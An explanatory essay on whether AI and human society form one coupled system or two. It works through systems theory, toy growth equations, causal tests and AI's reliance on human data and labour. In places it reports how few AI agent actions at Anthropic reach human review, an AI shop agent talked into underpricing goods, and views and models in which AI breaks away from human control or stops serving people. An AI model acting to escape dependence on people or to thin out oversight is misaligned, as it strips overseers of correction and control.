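# Are AI and Human Society One System or Two?

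## What does it mean to ask whether AI and human society are one system?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat people and AI systems as parts of one larger system. Others expect AI systems to trade, communicate and grow on their own, beside the human world. To illustrate the first view, suppose a woman with poor garden soil asks ChatGPT what to plant. She follows the advice, the beans do well, and she writes about them on a gardening site. A year later, a developer includes her post in the internet text used to train a new AI model. Her post then slightly influences the advice that the model gives other gardeners.

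The second group has a different case in mind, in which two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, handle the ordering for two companies and negotiate prices overnight in messages that no person reads. Something close to this happened in Project Vend, an experiment in which an agent, Claudius, ran a small shop in an office of the AI developer Anthropic. For the second phase, Anthropic added an AI "CEO". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* printed a sample of the messages between the two, in which they mostly congratulate each other on "eternal transcendence". People did eventually read these messages, however. The shop also had human customers, who talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their price in the first phase, according to The Decoder.

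Whether the gardener's case looks like one system and the night of messages like a second one depends on how far the observer follows each case. The gardener's post may never reach another model, and the agents' prices are for goods that people made and other people will buy.

### Systems and their boundaries

"System" has a fairly exact meaning in systems analysis. In *Thinking in Systems*, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (2008) defines a system as a set of elements, the connections between them, and a function or purpose for the whole. A football team has players, a coach and a ball. The rules and the players' talk connect them, and the purpose may be to win or only to get exercise. Sand that happens to lie on a road is not a system, because adding or removing some still leaves sand on a road.

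Meadows distinguishes a system from a heap by asking whether one can identify parts, whether the parts affect each other, whether together they produce an effect that differs from the effect of each alone, and perhaps whether that effect persists in a variety of circumstances. The gardener, ChatGPT and the gardening site are clearly parts that affect each other at least a little. We need evidence to determine whether millions of such exchanges add up to a lasting joint effect.

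Systems can also contain other systems, as a forest contains trees. A set of AI agents could likewise be a system in its own right and still belong to a larger one that includes people. "One system or two" is therefore shorthand for a dispute over how strongly people and AI affect each other, in which direction, and whether either could carry on without the other. Meadows adds that a system's identity depends more on its connections and purpose than on its elements. For example, a football team remains the same team when all its players are replaced, but not when it switches to the rules of basketball. By the same reasoning, OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT without much changing the arrangement between the service and its users, whereas a change in who supplies data to whom would alter it more.

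According to Meadows, a system has no single legitimate boundary; the right one depends on the question and the period it covers. A town that empties its sewage into a river has to consider the whole river, because other towns lie downstream. It may also have to consider the soil and groundwater, but probably not the next watershed. Her working rule is that an analyst can leave out anything unlikely to have much influence on the behaviour being studied over that period. She also warns against drawing the boundary too widely, which produces diagrams that run over several pages and connect everything with everything.

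For AI, the rule gives different boundaries for different questions. Someone checking whether tonight's planting advice is sound can treat a single conversation as the system, but someone predicting what gardeners will believe in ten years has to include the websites, the developers and the later models.

Where we draw a system's boundary doesn't change what affects what. The sewage reaches the next town wherever the planners drew their line. A writer who calls AI and society one system is partly choosing a question and partly making a claim about what affects what, and that claim can be false. It can also be too broad to be useful. Meadows holds that the world is a continuum without separate systems. Taken literally, that would make AI and society one system, but it would also put AI in one system with the ocean currents. A useful answer has to name the links that matter and say what they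 matter for and over how long.

### Models, training and use

ChatGPT runs on large language models (LLMs), programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Given the words "the beans need plenty of", a trained model rates "water" as likely to come next and "trousers" as unlikely. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) outlines the mechanism in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. An LLM passes its input through many layers of connected units. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that govern those connections, to reduce the difference between the model's output and the training data.

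Training an AI model and using it are separate events. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, the main round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Use, which engineers call inference, comes afterwards. When someone asks for help with a trip, the model draws on what it has already learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary.

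The gardener's question did not in itself change the model that answered it, but her post can change a later model if a developer collects it for training. People can also affect AI more quickly, because developers gather user feedback and update their products between the big rounds of training. ChatGPT has access to the web, so it could in principle retrieve her post soon after she publishes it, without any training. Since some of these effects are fast and others slow, an observer will see less of them in a week than in three years. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so even a weak influence per person could matter in total.

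Engineers use "AI system" to mean a finished product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is an AI system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Such a product may or may not be a system in Meadows's sense that we can usefully study apart from its users.

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on an LLM, that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools such as a memory, a browser or a computer interface. The agent Manus, for example, can search the web, develop software and make purchases online. A user often sets the goal in ordinary language, and the agent works towards it with much less supervision than a chatbot gets. The idea that AI is a second system, separate from human society, starts from the work an agent does between one human instruction and the next.

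### Coupling, feedback and emergence

Coupling is the degree to which a change in one system changes another. It can run one way, as in Schneider's example of a fixed camera above a beach that sends pictures to a network and receives nothing. It can also run both ways, as with a person who sends and receives through a phone.

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input, either directly or through other systems. Meadows's simplest example is a savings account: the balance determines the interest, and the interest raises the balance. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop between people and recommenders, the programs that suggest videos, products or routes. Developers train the recommender on users' choices, its suggestions influence what users choose next, and those choices become data for the next round of training.

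People and AI can influence each other without forming a loop. A customer who pays for ChatGPT affects OpenAI's finances, and the advice she receives affects her garden, but the two effects may be unrelated. They form a loop only if the advice changes something that then changes later advice. It is easy to show that people and AI influence each other, but much harder to show that such a loop exists.

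Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a group that arises from its members' interactions and that nobody built into any one of them. Pedreschi and colleagues describe how, in 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and into Leonia, a small New Jersey town with narrow, hilly streets. The traffic grew so thick that residents could not get out of their driveways. Each route made sense for the driver who received it, and no one had planned the jam. Neither the drivers nor the apps would have produced it alone, so it is the kind of joint effect Meadows looks for.

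Philosophers call a high-level pattern weakly emergent when it arises from low-level parts but is unexpected given the principles that govern those parts. Schneider takes this definition from David Chalmers. Strong emergence would mean that nobody could deduce the pattern from the parts, even in principle. Her argument about people and AI relies only on weak emergence, which also occurs in economies and ecosystems.

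### Four pictures

Most of the disagreement is among four views of how people and AI are linked now or will be in the future.

On one reading, AI and human society are one system because they shape each other so closely that neither's behaviour makes sense without the other's. Pedreschi and colleagues hold a cautious version of this view, which they call "coevolution". A bolder version is the "global brain", which Francis Heylighen defines as the network formed by all people on the planet and the technologies that connect them. Schneider argues that many users are becoming working parts of such a network. The idea still finds new advocates, and Undark's *Book Review* (2026) discusses a book arguing for an AI-powered global brain.

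On one view, AI and human society are two systems growing in parallel, with AI systems dealing mainly with one another and their economy expanding beside the human one. Forecasters who hold this view tend to expect a "fast takeoff", a sudden rise in what AI can do, while those who expect a slower rise more often place AI inside the human economy. The economist Robin Hanson has described a related parallel economy in which the workers are software copies of human minds.

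AI and society could be two systems with weak or one-way links. AI might influence people without their reactions influencing AI, or the two might barely affect each other. This view appears mostly as a working assumption. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that much of the research on recommenders looks at causation in only one direction. They describe an experiment on Twitter by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, which gave some users a personalised timeline and others a reverse-chronological one, and compared how far political messages spread. The comparison measures how the software affects users, but it was not designed to measure how users' reactions then affect the software. Huszár and colleagues may still believe that those reactions have an effect.

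One view is that AI is developing inside human society as part of one system, but that some of it will break away once it can do without people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky come near to this position. Schneider associates them with the view that an AI with general human-level ability improves itself faster and faster, and that people may get only one chance to control the result. A complete break would require self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machinery that could maintain and expand themselves without any human labour, physical or mental.

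Some of these pictures are compatible. Someone can accept the first as a description of today and still expect a separation in twenty years. Different kinds of AI may also fit different pictures. Pedreschi and colleagues single out recommenders because they influence so many daily choices, and contrast them with tools such as diagnostic software, which assist with a specific task. A single answer for "AI" as a whole may lump together cases that have little in common.

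### Three neighbouring questions

Whether AI is conscious is a separate question from whether AI and society are one system. A national economy is a standard example of a system, and it need not have experiences to count as one. Schneider's definition of a global brain includes adaptation, perception-like capacities and either goals of its own or an organisation in control, but not consciousness. She discusses consciousness in a guest post for the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, where she observes that chatbots learn to mimic human beliefs about minds and treats systems made from living neural tissue as more serious candidates.

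How intelligent AI is also doesn't determine whether AI and society are one system. The navigation apps that filled Leonia with cars were far from human-level intelligence, yet they were closely coupled to the drivers. A highly intelligent program on a disconnected computer would have almost no coupling to anyone. Schneider calls today's LLMs "savants", better than people at some things and worse at others, and thinks such uneven systems are enough for her argument.

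People can just as easily confuse whether AI and society are one system with whether AI is friendly. A close link can harm people even when no one involved means them harm, as the residents of Leonia found, and a separate system could in principle leave them alone. Schneider sets H. G. Wells's hope for a shared world memory beside George Orwell's warning about an organisation with a monopoly on truth. She treats the choice between those futures as a further question, to ask once we know what sort of network exists.

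The answer matters mainly because it affects how much influence people keep. If AI continues to depend on human work, data and spending, this dependence gives people influence over it, though problems on either side will also spread to the other. If AI can grow without depending on people, that influence weakens, and people would have to secure their place beforehand by building AI systems that share their values or by keeping the economic links between AI and society strong.

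## What observations would tell one system from two?

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building that looks like several systems after a few hours and like one system after several days. Its outside walls insulate perfectly, the walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles hardly insulate at all. At the start, thermometers in the cubicles show widely different temperatures. Several hours later, the cubicles within any one room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a great deal. Several days later, the whole building has nearly one temperature.

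Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, called such a system nearly decomposable. The components within each part interact strongly with each other and only weakly with those in other parts. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them "in only an aggregate way" in the long run. To forecast one room's temperature days ahead, for example, we need a single reading from each of the other rooms, not one from every cubicle.

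When AI agents negotiate with each other overnight, what one agent offers depends on the other's last message and hardly at all on what people do before morning. Over several years, the same agents' prices depend on how much human customers spend, what electricity costs and which models developers release. A researcher who watches the agents for one night may therefore be right to report something like a separate system, while an economist who studies a decade may be right to find only one. The answer depends on the period studied, as Meadows's rule for drawing boundaries would suggest.

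Given Simon's point about aggregates, total spending on AI or the share of new text written by people is probably more informative about the long run than transcripts of individual chats.

The comparison with heat is limited because heat stops flowing once temperatures are equal, while economies and AI capacity can keep growing. That growth can turn a weak connection into a dominant one.

### Why growth curves cannot settle it

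A small invented example shows how. Let H be the size of the human economy and A the size of an AI economy, in the same units, and let H′ and A′ be the amounts by which they change per year:

H′ = hH + pA

A′ = aA + qH

Here h is the rate at which society would grow by itself, and a is the rate at which AI would grow by itself. Each unit of AI adds p units a year to society, and each unit of society adds q units a year to AI. The values below are illustrations, not estimates.

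Suppose h is 0.03, a is 0.30, and both p and q are zero. Then society grows at 3% a year and AI at 30%, and neither affects the other.

If p and q rise to 0.01, both economies eventually settle at a common growth rate, g. The two equations then become gH = hH + pA and gA = aA + qH, so (g − h)(g − a) = pq. With these values, g is just over 0.30. Society ends up growing at about 30% a year, ten times the rate it would have alone, but the ratio of H to A is p/(g − h), or only about 3.7%.

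The effect of the links takes years to show. If society starts at 100 and AI at 1, society's growth rate is 3.0% at the beginning, only 3.7% after ten years, 11% after twenty and 26% after thirty. In year ten, society is about 2% larger than it would have been without the links, a difference an economist could easily overlook. By year thirty, it is almost seven times as large as it would have been without them.

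An AI economy that cannot support itself might have h = 0.02, a = −0.20, p = 0.10 and q = 0.50. On its own, this AI shrinks by 20% a year, perhaps because its machines wear out and nobody replaces them. When it is joined to society, the same formula gives a common growth rate of about 16% a year, with society about 72% as large as AI.

The graph shows a large AI economy growing quickly. It would look exactly the same if society and AI had no links but each grew at 16% by itself, starting at the same relative sizes as in the linked case. More years of growth data would not distinguish the two cases. Cutting the links would, because AI that depends on people would begin to shrink, while the unlinked pair would keep growing as before.

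| Invented case | Growth while joined | Society after the cut | AI after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links | Society 3%, AI 30% | 3% | 30% |
| Weak links | Both about 30% | 3% | 30% |
| AI that depends on people | Both about 16% | 2% | −20% |

When the links are weak, nearly all the dependence is society's dependence on AI. If we set q to zero, so that AI gets nothing from people, both economies still settle at 30% growth, so equal growth rates don't show that two economies depend on each other.

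The example's least realistic assumption is that a is fixed. If robots learned to repair data centres and build chips, a would rise and could go from negative to positive without a visible bend in the curves. People who expect AI to break away from society are in effect predicting that a will become positive.

### Comparing the strength of links

The most direct test is to measure the links. Simon writes the heat flows in his building as a grid of numbers, where each entry is the rate of flow between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. When he groups the cubicles by room, the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and the numbers outside the blocks are zero or close to zero. If we could make such a grid for AI agents, companies and groups of people, a separate AI system would appear as a block of agents that affect one another strongly and everyone else weakly.

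The number of systems we find depends on the threshold, epsilon. Simon points out that if a chemist sets epsilon just below the strength of a covalent bond, the strongest kind in his example, each molecule counts as a separate system. If epsilon were below the strength of the weaker bonds between molecules, the whole substance would count as one system. An analyst who applies this test to AI should choose epsilon before looking at the data, since otherwise it would be easy to pick a value that gives the answer they prefer.

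Simon's entries measure how much one part responds to a difference in another, and message counts are a poor substitute, though agents' logs make them easy to collect. Agents can send one another thousands of messages in a night after a person has given them a single instruction, and that instruction may have determined what all the messages are about. To measure the link between the person and the agents, we would have to change the instruction and see how much of the night's work changes with it.

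An analyst can measure a link correctly and still be misled by it when the two sides differ greatly in size. In the weak-link case, p is only a thirtieth of a, and an analyst using an epsilon of 0.02 would report two systems. But once AI is large enough, about nine-tenths of society's growth comes through that link.

Simon found one exception to near-decomposability in the economy. Most industries depend mainly on a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to almost all of them. An AI economy that ultimately sells to human households would have the same exception, however much its agents traded among themselves.

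### Predicting one side from the other

Nobody has a complete record of the links between people and AI, so researchers often compare measurements of each over time. In a Granger causality test, named after the economist Clive Granger, they check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. For example, an analyst might predict the number of job advertisements for translators next month from earlier numbers, then add past figures for AI use. If the forecast reliably improves, AI use "Granger-causes" the advertisements. The analyst can then swap the two series to look for influence in the other direction.

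Transfer entropy, a related measure, gives the extra information, in bits, that one series' past provides about another's future. It doesn't require a straight-line relationship between them. *InfantConnect* (2026), a paper on software for analysing infants' brain signals, offers both measures.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) applies these methods to language, using a Granger test to look for a lasting effect of AI use on how much the complexity of writing varies. It compares a model that predicts this variation from past variation alone with one that also includes past AI use. The researchers could not observe AI use directly, so they estimated it from how predictable the text was. This is a problem because some of their measures of complexity also depend on predictability. They argue that variation in complexity differs enough from the overall rate of AI use to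 reduce the problem. That seems reasonable, though a direct record of who used AI would be much better.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measures influence between the users of a discussion thread. An LLM estimates the probability of one user's next post with and without another user's earlier posts as input. The difference indicates how much the second user's posts help predict the first user's. An analyst could run the same calculation on a person and a chatbot, in both directions.

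The result for a single chat would be unsurprising, however. According to *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), any informative prompt Granger-causes the LLM's output at every step, because the output depends on the prompt. That shows that the chatbot responds to its user, but not that the user's words affect later models or that millions of chats affect society. The same paper notes an objection from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, that Granger causality captures only prediction, not what would happen if someone intervened.

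There is also too little data on whole societies. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so quarterly economic figures since then provide about fifteen observations. The example settings for the Granger test in *InfantConnect* use the previous five time steps. With the same settings, fifteen quarters would leave ten usable observations from which to estimate eleven numbers (five for each series and a constant). Brain researchers don't have this problem because their instruments take hundreds of readings a second. Monthly data or comparisons between many towns would help, but an effect that takes ten years to build up may still be impossible to detect.

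This test can miss even a strong link when growth is perfectly smooth. Once the invented economies have settled, society's own past predicts its future exactly, so adding AI's past can't improve the prediction. The test would find no influence even in the case where AI would shrink without people. It works only when each side has ups and downs of its own.

People's expectations can cause the opposite mistake. If electricity companies build power stations because they expect AI companies to need them, new power stations will predict later growth in AI. Someone using the test would attribute some of that growth to the power stations, even if the AI companies would have found electricity elsewhere.

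### Shared causes

Two series can also predict each other because something else drives both. Suppose chips become much cheaper. AI developers, who watch chip prices closely, train larger models within a few months. Ordinary businesses take two years to buy better computers, and their output rises after that. AI growth would predict business growth two years ahead, and an analyst might conclude that AI had made businesses more productive, even if none of them had used it.

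Granger warned that leaving out a relevant variable could produce false results. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) simulated two signals that did not interact but had a common hidden cause, and the standard Granger test wrongly detected an influence between them. A variant that runs the series backwards in time can protect against some false results, but it could not rule out the hidden cause. According to *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026), more recent methods can warn that a hidden cause may be present but cannot identify it.

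When analysts suspect a particular cause, they can include it in the forecasts. In the example, they would add past chip prices to both forecasts and see whether AI growth still improved the prediction of business output. This would control for chip prices but not for unmeasured causes.

If orders from AI companies pay for new chip factories that make chips cheaper for everyone, then chip prices are partly a route by which AI affects society. An analyst who controls for chip prices would then remove some of the link between AI and society. We therefore have to know what moves chip prices before treating them as a shared cause.

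### Cutting the link

The removal test avoids much of this trouble. We take away one side, or the link between the sides, and observe what happens to the other, rather than asking what predicts what. In the equations, this means setting p and q to zero, after which each economy grows at its own rate. We need to observe both sides because a cut that ruins one may barely affect the other. For example, cutting off a diver's air supply endangers the diver but has almost no effect on the atmosphere.

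No one can run this test on the whole of society, but researchers can, for instance, take an AI assistant away from a small group of people who have been using it, or study what happens when a popular service fails for a day.

An accidental AI outage can have the same cause as the social changes that accompany it. If a power cut stops both a city's chatbots and its factories, someone comparing output before and after would wrongly blame the missing chatbots for some of the factories' losses. A fault in one AI company's software would make a better test, because the factories would still have power.

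Brief cuts also tend to underestimate slow dependence. The AI that shrinks by 20% a year without people would lose only about 0.4% in the first week, too little to notice among ordinary fluctuations. A real data centre could probably run for some time on the parts in its storeroom. Brief cuts can also overestimate dependence, because people who lose a tool today may struggle this week but learn to manage without it by next year. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the connection between short behavioural experiments and long-run change in mixed human and AI populations as an open question.

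A society may also react differently from one person. An office worker who loses access to ChatGPT can ask a colleague who still has it. If everybody loses access at once, that help disappears, but so does the disadvantage of competing against people with AI. Researchers therefore cannot estimate the effect on a society by multiplying the effect on one person by the number of users.

Finally, dependence is a matter of degree, and important changes can happen well before it reaches zero. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this in a model of natural selection among families of AI systems. The copies in a family share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can strike all of them. People then restore some copies, and the family may be able to restore some by itself. A copy can devote all its resources to multiplying or use some of them to serve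 people. Serving people slows a copy's multiplication in normal times, but it gives the copy an advantage after a failure if people preferentially restore the copies that served them.

Suppose that a shared failure strikes in 2% of training cycles, that serving people uses 10% of a copy's resources, and that people always identify the right copies to restore. Under their formula, if the AI family cannot restore itself, selection favours serving people 20% of the time. That share falls to zero once the family's own capacity for restoration reaches about a fifth of the human capacity. In this model, AI loses its incentive to help people long before it can restore itself as well as they can. A removal test that recorded only whether AI survives without people would not detect this loss.

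Lo and Zhao also find, under their assumptions, that AI that cannot restore itself never drives the human population to zero. As the human population falls, AI becomes more vulnerable to failures and shrinks too, which reduces the harm it does. Both results come from equations whose inputs nobody has measured, but they are a reason to measure how much of their own repair and restarting AI systems could do.

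### Luhmann's third answer

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) would have objected to the choice between one system and two, because he held that a system can be closed in its operations and still depend on its surroundings to exist.

In Luhmann's account of law, a court decides a case by referring to statutes and earlier rulings. It also depends on salaries, heating and the judges' brains, but none of these can serve as a legal reason. The court can consider money only as a legal matter, such as an unpaid debt. Luhmann called the lasting ties between a closed system and its surroundings structural coupling. For example, a contract ties law to the economy because it is both a legal obligation and an economic transaction.

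Applied to AI agents, this idea would mean that each message in a network of agents answers earlier messages according to what the agents have learned. People supply electricity, chips and money. They can also disturb the agents by typing something, but the agents' own processing determines what effect the text has. On this account, the network might be a system of its own even though it would stop within minutes of a power failure.

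This view fits some features of agents rather well, and it is a useful reminder that dependence and separateness can coexist. But it is very hard to see what would count against it. If people withdraw, a proponent can explain the agents' failure as structural coupling or their continued operation as closure. The removal test, which most clearly distinguishes the other views, therefore cannot test this one.

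It is also unclear where the closed system would begin. Luhmann held that society consists of communications and that human minds belong to its surroundings. An AI that reads and writes emails might then be taking part in society's communications, which would make AI and society one system again. The answer depends largely on what we count as an operation. A follower of Luhmann could make part of the claim testable by predicting that the agents' next messages depend far more on their own earlier messages than on anything people do. But this is another version of the prediction test, so it has the same problems, and it concerns the strength of links.

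### A coupled model without measurements

Several researchers have recently written equations that join people and AI in a single model. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) draws on ecology, where two species can benefit or harm each other, depending on conditions. Every human and AI agent in the model has physical, psychological and social states, which stand for resources, trust and legitimacy. AI agents also have a level of development. Mutual benefit raises these states, while conflict, governance and built-in limits restrain them.

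Chakraborty calculates the strength of the link between a person and an AI agent by multiplying their compatibility score by the amount of contact between them. The score is the average of how well what the AI supplies matches the person's needs and how well what the person supplies matches the AI's needs.

This average discards the difference between the two directions, which is the information we most need. Suppose an AI gives a person everything they want and needs nothing in return. The match is nearly perfect in one direction and zero in the other, so the score is about one half. The main equations then use the resulting strength in both directions, as if each side benefited equally. In terms of the earlier example, they set p equal to q for every pair. They can therefore represent mutual benefit, but not an AI that supports people without needing them, which is the case the removal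 test is supposed to detect.

The simulations use a simpler version with four quantities: the condition of people, the development of AI, governance and conflict. The human and AI sides have separate strengths, so this version can represent a benefit to only one side. Chakraborty ran it from 1,225 starting combinations of AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state in which neither side gained much. Removing governance reduced an index of coexistence from 0.991 to 0.320, and excessive governance reduced it to 0.352.

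These figures are not probabilities. The 52.5% is a share of the squares on a grid that the modeller chose, and it would change with a different grid or settings. None of the model's terms comes from measurements of real people or AI systems. Chakraborty acknowledges that the simulations do not aim to estimate real-world parameters and that someone would have to define the variables in measurable terms before using them empirically. The model is still useful for showing what follows from certain assumptions, for example that more governance is not always better. We cannot use it to determine whether AI and society are one system, because Chakraborty built it on the assumption that they are coupled.

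*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) draws somewhat more on data. It models AI capability alongside two human abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. The AI figures come from benchmarks, on which a leading model scored 46.7% of the maximum for the abilities the paper groups with reasoning and 66.0% for those it groups with knowledge. The human figures are for an invented but plausible person, whose reasoning falls from 100 to 88 between the ages of 20 and 60 while their knowledge rises from 100 to 105.

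The links between AI and human abilities are the least certain part of the model. Jolakoski and colleagues try a range of positive and negative values for AI's effect on human abilities rather than estimating it. For the effect of human abilities on AI, they divide the ceiling on AI's capability into a part that depends on human abilities and a part that does not, and say that both are difficult to estimate. They first set the independent part to zero, attributing all of AI's present capability to people, then raise it to as much as 48 on a scale of 100. Taken literally, the formula implies that without human ability AI could achieve nothing if the independent part is zero, but could still reach almost half of the scale if it is 48. The modellers therefore assume the answer to the removal test, and their one measured term, AI's present capability, is compatible with the whole range.

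### What each picture predicts

Today's links may change, so a single removal test cannot tell a lasting union from one that will later break up. We would have to repeat the test over the years and see whether AI's losses shrink. The table lists the results we would expect under each picture. Luhmann's answer has no column because it would be compatible with almost any of these results.

| Observation | One system | Two systems growing in parallel | Two systems with weak or one-way links | One system that later breaks apart |
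|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI economies grow at the same rate | Expected in the long run | Possible by coincidence or through a shared cause | Possible if growth on one side carries the other along | Expected before the break |
| Strength of links over several years | Strong between people and AI in both directions | Strong among AI systems, negligible between AI and people | Weak between people and AI, or strong in one direction only | Strong in both directions now, but AI's need for people fades |
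| Prediction, after allowing for shared causes such as cheaper chips | Each side's past helps to predict the other | Neither side's past helps much | One side's past helps at most, or both help slightly | Both help now, but people's past later stops helping to predict AI |
| AI after a cut lasting years | Shrinks or stalls | Grows almost as before | Carries on, unless the one strong link runs from people to AI | Shrinks if the cut comes early, carries on if it comes after the break |
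| Society after a cut lasting years | Changes a great deal | Carries on almost as before | Carries on, unless the one strong link runs from AI to people | Changes a great deal if the cut comes early; after the break, it depends on how much people still rely on AI |
| The same removal test, repeated over the years | AI's losses stay large | AI's losses stay small | Results stay roughly the same | AI's losses shrink towards zero |

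## What do AI systems still need from people?

If everyone on Earth vanished tonight and left the machines running, ChatGPT could still answer questions for a while, until something broke at a power station or data centre and nobody came to fix it. Today's AI therefore clearly fails the removal test. That leaves open which human contributions it would need soonest, and whether it is becoming less dependent on them.

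Some of these contributions, such as the text on the internet, would outlast the people who made them, but repairs would stop at once. In a milder version of the test, people stay alive but stop paying for AI or working on it. Money matters only in this version, because if everyone were gone there would be no one to pay.

### Text and feedback

LLMs learn mostly from text that people wrote, and that text would still exist if its writers disappeared. It is less clear whether AI needs people to keep writing. As AI-generated text spreads, a developer who collects new web pages trains partly on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned in a 2024 paper that models degrade when each generation is trained on the previous one's output, a problem called model collapse.

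For example, suppose the dates on which gardeners sow beans follow a bell curve. A model learns the curve and generates 100 dates from it. A second model learns only from those 100 dates. It fits its own curve by maximum likelihood, which means picking the bell curve under which those dates are most probable, and generates 100 more for the next model to learn from.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the dates from their own mean. That mean sits in the middle of the sample, which is rarely the exact centre of the old curve, so the distances are slightly too small. If the old variance is σ², the expected new variance is σ² − σ²/100, a fall of 1%. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

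The median run ends even lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually wide samples raise the average. Dividing by 99 rather than 100 would remove the bias, but the median run would still end at about 36%. In either case, the later models contain less and less information about gardeners who sow very early or very late.

With 10,000 dates per generation, the expected variance would fall by only about 1% over the 100 generations. But larger samples only delay the problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) recommends keeping some real data instead, and reports that even 1% qualitatively changes the outcome.

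We can see why by following the error in the average sowing date, with the width of the curve held fixed. If the first fit has an expected squared error of one unit and each generation replaces the data, each new sample adds another unit, so the hundredth fit has an error of 100 units. If instead every generation keeps all the earlier dates, including the real ones, the second fit averages two samples. The new sample's error then counts for half, so its square adds a quarter of a unit. The third sample adds a ninth. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a wide family of statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the original data.

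*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by contrast, finds that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that the effect can be worse in larger models. But it partly measures something different from the work on accumulation. It holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one, and it compares the result with training on real data alone. The work on accumulation tests whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. A model can be permanently somewhat worse than it would have been with more real data without getting worse with each generation. *Position* (2025) adds that when data accumulate, the error stays bounded even though the real share of the total falls towards zero. So preventing runaway collapse doesn't require a fixed share of real data, though having one is sufficient.

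For the removal test, this means that AI needs the archive of human text much more than new human text. The archive would go out of date, since it could not describe next year's bean disease, but a camera in a bean field could supply real data about that disease without anyone writing about it. Only people can supply fresh evidence of how people talk and what they want, and AI now influences both.

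Developers have also partly replaced human answers with automated checks in tasks that allow them. A model attempts a programming problem many times, software tests each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean can check every step of a proof, and the result can serve as a training signal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that an AI system proved an open conjecture by the third day of its run and then improved the result twice, and that Lean accepted the final version.

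This seems to have replaced people mainly as a source of worked answers in programming and mathematics. A general model still first learns language from a large body of human text. Citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company increasingly uses its model Claude to generate and process training data, but this does not establish the proportion. Many useful tasks also have no quick check. For example, someone has to wait a season and inspect the crop to find out whether advice on planting beans was good.

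Human feedback is becoming scarcer relative to the amount of work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, automated monitors at Anthropic examined more than a billion of its agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. These figures describe supervision, not training, but they show how few of the agents' actions a person now sees. People designed the monitors and still decide what the 50 or so weekly cases mean.

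### Research direction

AI companies employ researchers to choose which experiments to run and to judge the results. To estimate how much of this work Claude does, Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and placed the work on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

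According to Mint, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic produced these ratings itself, using its own models. The 26% reflects how people and Claude currently divide the work and doesn't measure how much would continue without people.

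OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that its agents had needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. This figure excludes failed tasks, so it probably understates how much help the agents need.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to examine how much AI speeds up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If both central figures are right, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

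Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The benchmarks also use tasks that are easy to verify, so they may exaggerate the improvement. In quick polls, employees gave much higher estimates, up to 12 times their usual speed, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

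Even a perfect measurement of the speed-up would tell us only what research loses without AI, and we want to know what it loses without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, illustrates the difference with farming in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% without machines, and by 100% without people, because tractors need drivers. The two losses need not add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive.

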